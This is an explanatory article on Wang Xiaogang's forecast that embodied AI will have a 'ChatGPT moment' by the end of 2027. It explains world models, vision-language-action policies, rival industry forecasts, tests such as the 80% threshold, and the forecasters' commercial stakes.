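# The forecast of a "ChatGPT moment" for robot brains by the end of 2027

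## What Wang Xiaogang predicted, and the background needed to follow it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot. On 21 August 2026 Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese startup ACE Robotics, forecast that the field would have its "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2027. The phrase refers to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought large language models from research into everyday use within months. For robots, it means roughly the point when the models that control them become general enough for people to use robots more widely.

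Wang made the forecast to Reuters at his company's booth at the World Robot Conference in Beijing (Laurie Chen, 2026). He said the company expected the moment by the end of 2027, "driven by world models and environmental data capture". But even if the turning point came by then, he said, it would probably take "another four to five years to see broad commercial implementation" across sectors, which puts broad use somewhere between late 2031 and late 2032. The headlines kept only the nearer date and made the forecast sound more certain. Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) uses "will", while Wang said "expect" and "even if".

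Reuters first called Wang chief executive, then corrected his title to chairman. The uncorrected version still circulates, for instance as Asharq Al-Awsat's *ACE Robotics CEO* (2026), but his quotes are the same in both versions.

### Wang and his company

Wang comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China, did research at MIT and co-founded SenseTime in 2014, according to zhangxinyue's profile *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (2026). SenseTime grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and was among the first firms to sell computer vision at scale. Wang was still an executive director there in December 2025, when SenseTime announced in *ACE ROBOTICS to Open-Source Kairos 3.0 World Model* (2025) that he had become chairman of ACE.

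ACE Robotics (大晓机器人, or Daxiao, in Chinese) dates from July 2025. The financial technology company Ant Group led its first funding round, and a SenseTime investment fund increased its existing stake, as Zhang and Xing report in *ACE Robotics Completes Angel Round Financing*. ACE makes models, and its software runs on humanoid robots from Unitree, AgiBot and Fourier. In November 2026, *不做身体专做大脑，大晓机器人去哪儿？* (止戈见闻, 2026) reported that ACE had publicly ruled out building its own robot bodies. It does help design hardware, though. KrASIA's interview with Wang, *SenseTime deepens its push into embodied intelligence with ACE Robotics*, describes a 360-degree camera module that ACE developed with the camera maker Insta360 because the cameras on existing robot dogs sat too low to pick up traffic lights.

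The company's central product is a world model (a term explained below) called Kairos, or Kaiwu in Chinese. A month before the forecast, ACE Robotics (2026) had announced Kairos 3.1, the newest version at the time. The two things Wang said would bring the moment about, world models and environmental data capture, are the two things his company works on. People tend to found companies around what they already believe, so this overlap doesn't count against him. But the forecast also describes ACE's business plan, and Wang has obvious reasons to want investors and customers to accept it.

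### Why a robot that can dance cannot tidy a room

Chinese humanoid robots can run, dance and do backflips. Yet in The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), Gao Yang, co-founder of the robotics startup Spirit AI, calls the brain "the weakest link" in the machine. This seems wrong to an outsider, because a backflip looks much harder than picking up a sock.

A choreographer fixes a robot's dance in advance, so even a difficult move like a backflip is the same every time. The floor is flat, the robot touches nothing else, and nearly all the information its controller needs is about the robot's own body: joint angles, tilt, and the load on each foot. Engineers can reproduce all of that quite well in a physics simulator, where the simulated robot can fall a million times before they try the controller on a real machine.

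Nobody can supply a robot's movements in advance for an unfamiliar room, because nobody knows where the socks are. The robot has to recognise objects that appear nowhere in its training data, work out where each belongs, and then touch them. The Kairos Team's *Kairos* (2026), the technical report on ACE's model, gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. The clouds outside the window don't affect the outcome, but the cup's mass, its friction and the pose of the hand do, and a small change in any of these can decide whether the grip holds. Liu Chunxiao, ACE's vice-president for research and development, said in 模速空间's *模速校友会｜对话大晓机器人刘春晓* (2026) that research on self-driving cars is about how to avoid collisions, while research on embodied AI is about how to collide better. Wang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in the interview that KrASIA carried in translation, that learning from camera images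 alone may be enough for dancing or shadowboxing, but not for moving a bottle or tightening a screw, which depend on force, touch and friction that a camera does not record.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told the same Beijing conference that a model with enough data from a fixed scene can succeed close to 100% of the time, but that the rate drops sharply if the object or the surroundings change. He named this failure to generalise as the main reason robots have not moved into homes and factories in large numbers. *具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”何时到来？* (宋, 2026), which reports his remarks, gives no figure for the drop.

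Long tasks are harder to complete reliably. Liu breaks a load of laundry into about 19 elementary skills, from fetching the clothes and pressing the machine's buttons to folding and putting away. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot managed each skill 95% of the time, that failures were independent and that it could not recover from any of them. It would finish the laundry 0.95¹⁹ of the time, or about 38%. To finish 90% of loads, it would need to manage each skill more than 99.4% of the time. Liu strongly emphasizes noticing and repairing errors because a robot that can retry a failed step can still finish the task.

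Because the two kinds of difficulty are different, engineers commonly handle them in separate layers of software. Chinese roboticists call these layers the "brain" and the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. The cerebellum keeps the robot upright and drives its joints. The robot brain, the subject of Wang's forecast, is the model that turns what the robot senses and what a person asks of it into movements to attempt.

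An episode from the weeks after the forecast shows the division between a robot's brain and the control of its movements. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how it could paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Astra looked at the camera images and chose where the tip of the arm should go next. A conventional routine called inverse kinematics then worked out the joint angles needed to reach that point. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds. The model could not compute fast enough. A robot's brain can take a moment to choose which bottle to pick up, but a walking robot falls over if it waits that long for its next command.

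### The vocabulary, with a shelf as the example

Suppose a robot is in a small shop at night with a crate of water bottles and has been told to put them on the second shelf. ACE is deploying its models in settings that include unstaffed shops like this one.

The policy, written π, is the part of the software that decides what the arm does next. It takes in the robot's current observation o (camera images, joint positions, perhaps readings from touch sensors) and the goal g, and outputs an action a, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left and close it". In symbols, a = π(o, g). The robot repeats this until the crate is empty.

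A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one kind of policy, a neural network that maps images and a written instruction directly to actions. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Many of these come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while the system records the images and movements. Chen describes workers in exoskeletons repeating simple motions hundreds of times a day to produce such recordings. After training on enough recordings of bottles being placed on shelves, the network produces similar movements when it receives similar images. Critics say that it is just memorising which motion goes with which image, and that glare on the shelf or a tilted bottle is enough to make it fail. Wang's criticism is milder. In an interview with 王迪 (2026), in *王晓刚回应“机器人大脑原地踏步”论*, he granted that VLAs cope to some extent with fairly static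 scenes, but said they are weak in scenes that keep changing.

A world model instead takes the present scene and an action the robot might take, and predicts what the scene will look like afterwards: o′ = f(o, a). For the shelf, that means predicting that a bottle will slide in neatly if the gripper approaches from the front, but knock over its neighbour if the gripper comes in from the side. The *Kairos* report points out that a robot has to compare the futures that would follow from different movements, so an ordinary video model can continue a scene plausibly and still be no use to the robot.

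The industry uses the term "world model" loosely, and Wang has complained about it. In KrASIA's *why world models alone will not solve robotics deployment problem* (2026), he says a single system should understand a scene, generate what might come next and predict the result of an action, and that much of what competitors sell as world models lacks at least one of these abilities. The boundary between world models and VLAs is also blurry. Kairos is a world-action model, a hybrid that learns to predict future video and robot actions together, so it can serve as a policy itself. The navigation module that ACE launched for robot dogs in December 2025 ran on a VLA, according to SenseTime. The company's argument is about which approach will scale, and it has been willing to sell both.

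Simulators and world models are easy to confuse because both let a robot rehearse. In a conventional simulator, programmers write the laws of motion and somebody builds a digital copy of the shop, shelf by shelf, whereas a world model has to learn from recordings how bottles behave. ACE uses both. Gasgoo's *ACE Robotics Releases Embodied General Model ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) describes a companion system called Mundo, which reconstructs real scenes and simulates their physics so that engineers can train and check policies before a robot tries them.

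Robots also differ in how much help they have had with the particular shop. If a robot can restock a shelf in a shop that played no part in its training, with a product it has never handled, engineers call the performance zero-shot. If it fails, they may record a few dozen demonstrations on the spot and train the existing model a little further on them, which is called fine-tuning. A newer option falls between the two. Researchers at Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University left GPT-6 Astra unchanged and included a few demonstrations in its input when the task began. 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法* (2026) contrasts this method with the usual cycle of collecting data, training a policy and deploying it. These distinctions matter when a company publishes a success rate, because a 90% score after fine-tuning in the test shop is little evidence of how the robot would perform in a new shop,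 which is what a "ChatGPT moment" is about.

Last, a robot operates in a closed loop if it checks the result of each action and corrects the next one. Say the bottle slips from the gripper halfway to the shelf. In a closed loop, the next camera image shows the bottle on the floor, and the policy can try to pick it up. In an open loop, the robot would finish its planned motion with an empty gripper. Wang also uses "closed loop" in a broader, commercial sense. He told Wency Chen (2026), in *China's robot firms' lament*, that the industry's most critical challenge was to link hardware, data, models and real workplaces in a closed loop, so that robots at work produce the data that improves the next model.

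### The claims inside the forecast

With these terms in hand, Wang's two sentences separate into five claims:

- Robot models will cross a threshold of generality comparable to the one ChatGPT marked for language. People in the industry define that threshold differently.
- World models will be what gets them across it.
- The training data will come from environmental data capture, ACE's method of recording people at real work with light sensors that they wear or that stand around them. Wang considers the industry's existing stock of robot data far too small.
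- This will happen by the end of 2027.
- Broad commercial use will follow four to five years later.

Wang closely links the first three. In his interview with 王迪 at the same conference, he said the moment requires enough data and a world model that can learn physical laws and cause and effect from that data. It is easy to imagine robot brains reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 without meeting both conditions, in which case his date would be correct even though he was wrong about the cause.

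Wang has since moved partly in that direction. According to 金融界's *大晓机器人董事长王晓刚：具身智能“GPT时刻”将至* (2026), he told a developer conference held by the robot maker EngineAI on 25 November 2026 that Astra had changed the outlook within two months, and that he now expected rapid breakthroughs in the coming months to a year. He said that a robot with a general-purpose model behind it can explore for itself when facing a new body, place or task, and learn from a few examples without large-scale data collection. This does not strictly contradict what he said in August about the data needed to train a model, because it concerns adapting one that already exists. But his emphasis was very different. In August he credited the coming breakthrough to world models and recordings of people at work, and in November to a general-purpose model from OpenAI. He still saw room for companies like his own, because the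 makers of general-purpose models have no robots and so get little feedback from real workplaces.

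## What would count as a ChatGPT moment, and when others expect it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reported a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that same month. By October 2025, OpenAI was counting 800 million users a week. OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, since 2020. The main change in late 2022 was that anyone with a browser could talk to an improved version for free.

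A "ChatGPT moment" can mean a jump in what models can do, in how many people use them, or in how much investors will pay for them. Journalists usually mean public use. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) traces the phrase to "iPhone moment", which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, applied to ChatGPT in 2023. In that article, a "ChatGPT moment" is the point at which a product goes from concept to widespread adoption. An earlier China Daily article, *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), describes a breakthrough that lets ordinary people feel a technology's practical value.

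Wang Xiaogang must be talking about capability, since he expects broad commercial use only years after the moment. A breakthrough in robot brains couldn't spread the way ChatGPT did, because each user would need a robot. According to an industry report cited by Baptista, Park and Chen in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, China accounts for 97% of the world's humanoid shipments and delivered just over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.

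Investment in robots has run ahead of both capability and use, so a ChatGPT moment defined by a rush of money would already have happened. Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, two days before Wang Xiaogang's forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, reports that the company raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion, and that the valuation reached $66 billion once trading opened. According to Unitree's prospectus, most of its customers are universities and research institutions.

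### Wang Xiaogang's own definition

Wang Xiaogang gave Reuters a date for the ChatGPT moment but no test for whether it had arrived. He came closest to giving one in an interview that 王迪 published two days later, where he described the moment as the point at which embodied AI generalises better and shows real "emergence", meaning abilities that nobody specifically trained. He expected clear signs of emergence within about half a year, with robots surprising people by completing tasks they hadn't been taught. For 2027 he hoped for better performance across different settings, new skills, and perhaps several thousand robots working routinely in shops and hotels.

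None of this has a defined threshold for success. Robots will almost certainly generalise better at the end of 2027 than they did in August 2026, and at least one will do something it wasn't taught. He gives numbers only for inputs and sales, and both could reach those numbers on schedule without the robots becoming general.

He may have based the date at least partly on his company's schedule for collecting one of those inputs, data. He told 王迪 that ACE aimed to have around ten million hours of it by the end of 2027, which is also when he expects the milestone. CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (2026) reports the same data target from a panel at the Boao Forum in March.

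In November he credited GPT-6 Astra instead, a big change from a year earlier, when zhangxinyue reported him saying that robots would "never understand the real physical world by reading articles or looking at pictures". Astra was new evidence and he was right to respond to it, but his date barely moved even though his reasons for it had changed.

### The 80% test

The most developed test comes from Unitree's Wang Xingxing. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying in Shanghai in November 2025 that a humanoid should carry out about 80% of the tasks people give it in speech or writing, in a real place it doesn't know. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, he added that the robot must manage this in 80% of unfamiliar places, according to 机器人前瞻's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026). In August he changed the setting to a household.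 By 22 October, the robot had to complete about 80% of the "main tasks", according to 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026).

On the simplest reading, a robot attempts many chores and passes if it finishes 80% of them. Most chores are chains of steps, so the laundry arithmetic applies here too. With ten steps, independent failures and no retries, a robot that completes each step 98% of the time finishes 82% of its chores (0.98¹⁰), while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes 60% (0.95¹⁰). To pass, a robot must complete each step 97.8% of the time for a ten-step chore, and 98.8% of the time for the 19-step load of laundry.

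Second tries raise the success rate a lot. If the robot notices every failed step and can attempt it once more, the success rate for each step rises from 95% to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and the robot finishes the ten-step chore 97.5% of the time. That estimate is generous, since some failures, such as dropping a glass, allow no second try. Still, a robot with fairly mediocre skills that can repair its mistakes could pass where a more skilful robot that can't would fail.

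Measuring the 80% precisely takes many trials. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about 8 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,500 trials. The "80% of settings" requirement is harder to check, because a hundred chores in one flat only measure how well the robot works in that flat. If a team tried its robot in 20 unfamiliar homes and found it good enough in 16, the margin on its 80% would be nearly 18 points.

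The figure is also ambiguous. "80% of tasks" might mean that the robot succeeds four times in five at whatever it tries, or that it does four kinds of chore in five reliably and can't do the rest. An owner would have to check everything the first robot did, but could learn which chores not to give the second. Wang He, the founder of the Beijing humanoid maker Galbot, has a similar criterion, which was reported in both forms within a month. In July China Daily reported it as a success rate of 70% to 80% on tasks the model was never trained for. In August Baptista and colleagues reported it as the ability to do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training.

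Combining the two 80% figures lowers the threshold further. A robot could meet it by completing 80% of tasks in 80% of homes and none in the rest, which is 64% of tasks overall.

Wang Xingxing's test also sets no time limit or budget. SenseTime, ACE and other organisations tested Astra on putting a pen into a pen holder, which takes a person a few seconds. It took more than four hours and cost $55, according to 虎嗅's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Under Wang's wording, that would count as a task completed from an instruction.

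Human help is another gap. 金融界 reports that Wang Xiaogang, at the November conference where he revised his forecast, listed four kinds of company that the robot industry needs. One was an operator that watches robots remotely, steers them when necessary and takes over quickly when something goes wrong. He had earlier told 王迪 that privacy makes this kind of supervision hard to use in homes. So a robot could pass in a hotel with a remote operator's help and still be unusable in an unfamiliar household, the setting in Wang Xingxing's August version. *GPT-6 Astra来了，稚晖君为什么说本体越来越重要?* (申, 2026) describes a measure, proposed by the robot maker AgiBot, that would account for human help. It multiplies the number of robots on duty by the hours they work on their own and by how efficiently they produce, so a robot that needs rescuing every ten minutes scores badly. Other companies would have to adopt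 the measure before it could settle whether a robot had passed.

A test that a company could clearly fail might put a robot in fifty homes its developer has never seen and give it twenty chores in each, chosen by the residents. The robot would get one spoken instruction per chore and no help from a remote operator, and it could take at most twice as long as a person would need. Even with fifty homes, the margin of error on the share where the robot succeeds would be about 11 percentage points. Nobody has committed to a test this specific, so there is plenty of room to disagree in January 2028 about whether the moment has come.

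### The forecasts so far

Wang Xingxing's forecasts are the easiest to follow over time, although he hasn't always used "ChatGPT moment" to mean the same thing. In a June 2025 interview reported in *China's Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing* (Ngo, 2025), he used it for the time when robots truly enter workplaces and homes, and said this was still some time away. He also said that robots would gain general abilities, such as tidying rooms, within a year or two. That is close to what he later called the ChatGPT moment.

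Reports of the Unitree CEO's August 2025 speech conflict. Zhang's (2025) article is headlined *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*, but its text gives one to three years for robots that can work by themselves in unfamiliar places. A year later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he had said five years at the latest. Most likely he gave a fast case of one to three years and a slow case of up to five, and the headline included only the slow one.

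His speech of 20 August 2026 produced opposite headlines. Reuters described robots as "poised" for their moment, while Fortune described them as "still years from" it. He had said that the industry was marching towards the moment, and that it would take two to three years in a good scenario and five to ten in a slow one. Reuters included the longer range under a subheading about a leap "still a few years away", so anyone who read beyond the headline would have learned much the same as Fortune's readers. The next day, in the article that carried Wang Xiaogang's forecast, Laurie Chen gave the speaker's timeline only as "two to three years at the earliest", which made the two men's forecasts look closer together than they were.

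Seven weeks later, Wang Xingxing said at an industry fair in Shanghai that the turning point might be only a year or two away, and that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might completely solve the problem of embodied intelligence, according to 胡 (2026), in *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*. At the end of November he said he was very hopeful that a robot would pass the 80% test in 2027 or 2028, according to the news agency 财联社 (2026), in *王兴兴最新判断*.

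| When | Who | What he said | Dates this implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Just around the corner | None given | Speech at the CES trade show |
| Jun 2025 | Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Some time away, but general household abilities in 1–2 years | Mid-2026 to mid-2027, for the abilities | Ngo |
| Aug 2025 | Wang Xingxing | 1–3 years, 5 at the latest | Aug 2026 to Aug 2028, Aug 2030 at the latest | Zhang; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
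| Nov 2025 | Wang Xingxing | Whoever does it next year or the year after will lead the world | 2026 or 2027, as a condition only | City News Service |
| Jan 2026 | Jensen Huang | It is here | Already reached | CES announcement |
| Mar 2026 | Wang Xingxing | 1–2 or 2–3 years at the fastest | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 | 机器人前瞻 |
| Mar 2026 | Wang Xiaogang, ACE | About two more years | About Mar 2028 | CnTechPost |
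| Jul 2026 | Wang He, Galbot | By the end of 2028 | End of 2028 | China Daily |
| 20 Aug 2026 | Wang Xingxing | 2–3 years at best, 5–10 at the slowest | Aug 2028 to Aug 2029, or Aug 2031 to Aug 2036 | Baptista and colleagues |
| 21 Aug 2026 | Wang Xiaogang | By the end of next year | End of 2027 | Chen |
| 12 Oct 2026 | Wang Xingxing | Perhaps a year or two | Oct 2027 to Oct 2028 | 胡 |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Peng Zhihui, AgiBot | Should be soon | None given | 申 |
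| 25 Nov 2026 | Wang Xiaogang | Rapid breakthroughs within months to a year | By Nov 2027 | 金融界 |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Wang Xingxing | Very hopeful for next year or the year after | 2027 or 2028 | 财联社 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, Wang Xingxing moved his earliest date for a ChatGPT moment from August 2026 to August 2028, so it went from one year away to two. Less than eight weeks later, he had brought it forward by ten months. He cited GPT-6, which is a reasonable basis for changing a forecast. But if one product release can move an expert's estimate that far, none of these dates can be relied on to within a year.

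The ranges are also too wide to learn much from. None of Wang Xingxing's forecasts has failed yet, because the latest date in each is still to come. The first real test of them will be in mid-2027, when the period in his remark about tidying rooms ends. In October he was still saying, 财经网 reports, that robots might tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Wang Xiaogang's forecast can be checked sooner, but it is much vaguer: he expects visible emergence within half a year, or by around February 2027.

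In August 2026, Wang Xiaogang's date was about a year ahead of Wang He's and further ahead of most of Wang Xingxing's range. Others at the conference were more optimistic. The business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 (2026) interviewed founders of more than ten robotics companies there for *多位创始人齐发声*. Some thought the industry had already reached its tipping point, and some called Wang Xingxing conservative or even pessimistic. By December, Wang Xingxing had moved his forecast most of the way to Wang Xiaogang's date.

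Huang's two statements are hard to place among these meanings. Robots had plainly not had their moment by January 2026 in the public-use sense. They hadn't passed the 80% test either, since Wang Xingxing was still describing a missing capability in November. Huang was announcing new robot models at the time and seems to have meant that the underlying technology had arrived.

### Reasons to expect a later date

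Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, thinks the field is collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human hands depend on touch, sensed through thousands of receptors in the skin, which video of people at work doesn't capture. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures and put them into a useful form, but they have no comparable tradition for touch. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

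Wang Xiaogang agrees with part of this. He has said that tightening a screw takes information a camera doesn't record. Liu told 模速空间 that ACE addresses this by putting force and touch readings into the model alongside images and instructions. More recently, a team at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it the readings from touch sensors in the gripper as pictures. 虎嗅 reports that its average success on a set of touch-dependent tasks rose from 76.3% to 93.8% without further training of the model. The result supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but counts against the idea that robots need a long tradition of touch data before they can use it.

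Brooks could also be right about hands even if a robot passes Wang Xingxing's test on schedule. A robot with clumsy fingers can carry a crate or pick up socks. The test doesn't specify which household tasks count, and whether such a robot could do 80% of them depends on how many involve buttons, zips or jar lids.

Wang Hao, co-founder and technology chief of the robot-brain company X Square, is sceptical on different grounds. In *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (胡, 2026), he sorts the industry after Astra into people who have surrendered to the general-purpose models, people who think that adding enough data to those models will finish the job quickly, and people preparing for a protracted war. He puts X Square in the last group. He argues that most existing data lacks feedback from physical interaction, and that more hours of the same kind of data won't supply it. If he is right, ACE could reach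 ten million hours by the end of 2027 and still lack the data it needs, unless those hours include that feedback.

Another startup founder, Chen Boyuan, told a September audience that GPT-6 might need 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup with a gripper. He said a delay of 100 milliseconds goes unnoticed in a chat window, but on a robot it can use up three control cycles while the scene changes. He concluded that physical AI needs its own foundation models. His argument is more of an objection to Astra than to Wang Xiaogang's August forecast, which relied on such models, but it does count against the November forecast. 申 reports that AgiBot's Peng Zhihui sees ways around the slowness, such as distilling the large model into a smaller one and leaving fast movements to separate layers of software.

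Jia Peng, co-founder of the startup 至简动力, accepts that Astra generalises across spaces and settings but says it has no productive value yet. He wants a "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's programming agent, when robots do useful work, and he puts that three to five years away. Wang Xiaogang also expects years between capability and productivity, and their disagreement is mostly about which event to call the ChatGPT moment.

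The optimists' best reply is that OpenAI didn't optimise Astra for handling objects, so its weaknesses may shrink once developers add data about physical contact. Wang Xingxing's hopes for GPT-7 follow similar reasoning, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested that model, and the evidence of how hard OpenAI is working on robotics is mixed. 虎嗅 describes a sharp rise in its robotics hiring in September, whereas 胡 (2026), in *王兴兴谈“盈利不是唯一指标”*, mentions reports in November that it had dissolved its separate robotics team. Wang says the models have basically solved reasoning and planning but not what he calls the last few millimetres, where a movement has to be corrected as the robot makes contact. He expects a solution in one to three years, so it could take until late 2029.

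Researchers are divided as well. 虎嗅 reports an investor's account of a poll of more than a hundred people at IROS, a major robotics conference, in the autumn. About a third thought that robotics research was finished, overtaken by general models, while the largest group saw those models as tools. An informal poll retold by an investor is weak evidence for any precise claim, but it suggests that Astra has changed the expectations of specialists as well as those of people selling robots.

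### What the forecasters have at stake

ACE raised more than $100 million over several rounds in the first half of 2026, according to Chen. 模速空间 reports "several hundred million dollars" in half a year, and 止戈见闻 reports the same amount over four months. These figures are compatible with Reuters's, which is only a lower bound. Wang Xiaogang also told Reuters that he wants to list the company "as early as permitted". Chinese rules typically require at least three fiscal years of operation, and ACE started in July 2025, so a listing would probably have to wait until the second half of 2028 or 2029. A breakthrough at the end of 2027 would be well timed to help the listing.

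The same schedule limits what he can gain from exaggerating, because anyone buying shares in 2028 or 2029 will know whether the breakthrough happened. The forecast can influence only the private investors he needs before then, and they have become harder to persuade. 虎嗅 reports that funding for embodied AI fell back in September and that investors had begun asking whether general-purpose models would replace the companies they were backing. Wang Xiaogang addressed that worry directly in November, when he insisted that there was still room for companies like ACE.

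Wang Xingxing's August forecast looks like the opposite case, because he lengthened his timeline the day after investors multiplied the value of his company, Unitree. Baptista and colleagues quote a robotics consultant, Georg Stieler, who found him "notably sober" compared with the mood around the listing. The shares fell on the day of the forecast, by 11% according to Reuters and about 19% according to Fortune (Reuters may have filed before the close). Still, the forecast shouldn't be read as pure candour, because Unitree had already collected its money and the head of a newly listed company has good reason not to make promises that shareholders can hold against him.

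A speaker's stake in a forecast makes an unsupported prediction less informative, because the speaker might well have made it anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that you give the 2027 date a 25% chance before hearing from Wang Xiaogang, and that he would predict it 90% of the time if it were going to come true and 60% of the time if it weren't. His prediction then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and your estimate rises to 33%. If he had no stake, he might predict the date only 20% of the time when it wasn't going to come true, and your estimate would rise to 60%. His stake reduces the increase but doesn't make the date less likely than it was before he spoke. It also has no bearing on a test result that other people can repeat.

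The companies' explanations reflect their commercial interests more clearly than their dates do. Wang Xiaogang, Wang He and Wang Xingxing all run firms that would profit from an early breakthrough, yet within five weeks in the summer of 2026 they gave dates ranging from the end of 2027 to as late as 2036. ACE's emphasis on world models fits what it sells. So does AgiBot's argument that good robot bodies, which it makes, will matter more whether or not general-purpose models succeed. The sceptics have commercial interests too. X Square sells specialised robot brains and would lose badly if OpenAI solved the problem first, and Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoids.

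## How a world model chooses a robot's actions

The technical case for world models starts with how little feedback a VLA gets from each demonstration. When it imitates an operator stacking shelves, its only feedback is how far its movement was from the operator's. For a one-armed robot, this feedback can be as little as seven numbers per step: three for where the gripper moves, three for how it turns and one for how far it opens. A model that predicts the next camera image gets feedback on everything in view, including whether a bottle slid, tipped or knocked over its neighbour.

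Video is also much easier to get than robot data. A clip of a person stacking shelves shows how bottles behave, but it can't teach a VLA which motor commands to output, because it contains none. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that most VLAs start from networks trained on still images and text, which contain little information about how scenes change over time.

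Suppose the shelf in a new shop is 10 centimetres higher than any shelf in the demonstrations. None of the recorded movements is right for it, but bottles still tip over when they catch on an edge, so a robot with a model of how bottles tip can in principle work out a new movement. Wang Xiaogang extends this argument to robot bodies. "The intelligence should be in the world model, not in a specific robot," he said in the talk that zhangxinyue reported. He doesn't think machines of very different shapes can share one brain, any more than people and dogs can, but he claims that knowledge about the world carries over and developers then adapt it to each body.

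There are also good arguments for VLAs. A robot can put a bottle down without predicting how the light will fall on it, so a model that learns to predict video may spend much of its capacity on details that don't matter to the task. Prediction also takes time, and small errors grow when a model bases each prediction on the last one. A VLA avoids both problems. Because it starts from a network trained on captioned images, it can also already tell sparkling water from still and identify the second shelf.

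Some evidence also favors VLAs. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with several world-action models trained on 60 hours of teleoperated towel-folding on a real robot. π0.5 succeeded more often than any of them and finished faster, but its developers had already trained it on other robot data. Without that earlier training, it did much worse than the models that had learned to predict video. So learning from video seems to make up for a shortage of robot data, but it's less clear how much it adds when robot data is plentiful.

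*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which researchers added world modelling to the same VLA in four ways. All four versions beat the one that learned only actions, and the gains were larger on long tasks. But the actions-only version already matched or beat strong published models under unfamiliar conditions. The experiment also shows that the two approaches can be combined, since a VLA can learn to predict the future as well.

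### Searching over imagined outcomes

The most direct way to use a world model is to try out movements in it and pick the best one. Meta's researchers did this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained a network on internet video (more than a million hours, according to the 2026 survey *World Models*). The network turns each image into a 16-by-16 grid, with 1,408 numbers summarising each square. The researchers hide parts of a video, and the network learns to predict the numbers for those parts rather than the pixels.

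The researchers then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's position. The second network predicts the next grid from the current grid and a movement, so it is a world model in the strict sense of o′ = f(o, a). Its training data included failed attempts, which are useful to a world model because a recording of a fumbled grasp still shows accurately what that movement does, whereas a policy that imitates the recording would learn to fumble.

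To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the result they want, and the first network turns it into a goal grid, z_goal. The robot then scores a candidate movement a by how far the predicted grid is from the goal:

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the current grid, s is the arm's current position, P is the second network's prediction, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. In the timed tests, the software drew 800 random movements, scored them all, and drew the next 800 from a distribution around the best ones. After ten rounds, it chose the average of the final distribution. The robot worked in a closed loop, making that one movement, then taking a new picture and starting the search again.

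Meta tested this in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. Using V-JEPA 2, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a 2024 VLA that the researchers had fine-tuned on a larger set of the same robot data, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The gap was much smaller for moving a box already in the gripper, where V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 75% of trials and Octo in 70%. V-JEPA 2 could grasp a box in only 25% of trials. Octo is fairly weak by current standards, so these results are better evidence of whether the method works in a new place than of whether it beats the best VLAs.

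Searching for each movement took 16 seconds, and a pick-and-place task allowed for 18 movements, so the robot could spend nearly five minutes just choosing how to move one cup. Searching with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, took four minutes per movement, because predicting a picture of the scene takes much more computation than predicting a summary of it. With Cosmos, the robot never completed the pick-and-place task.

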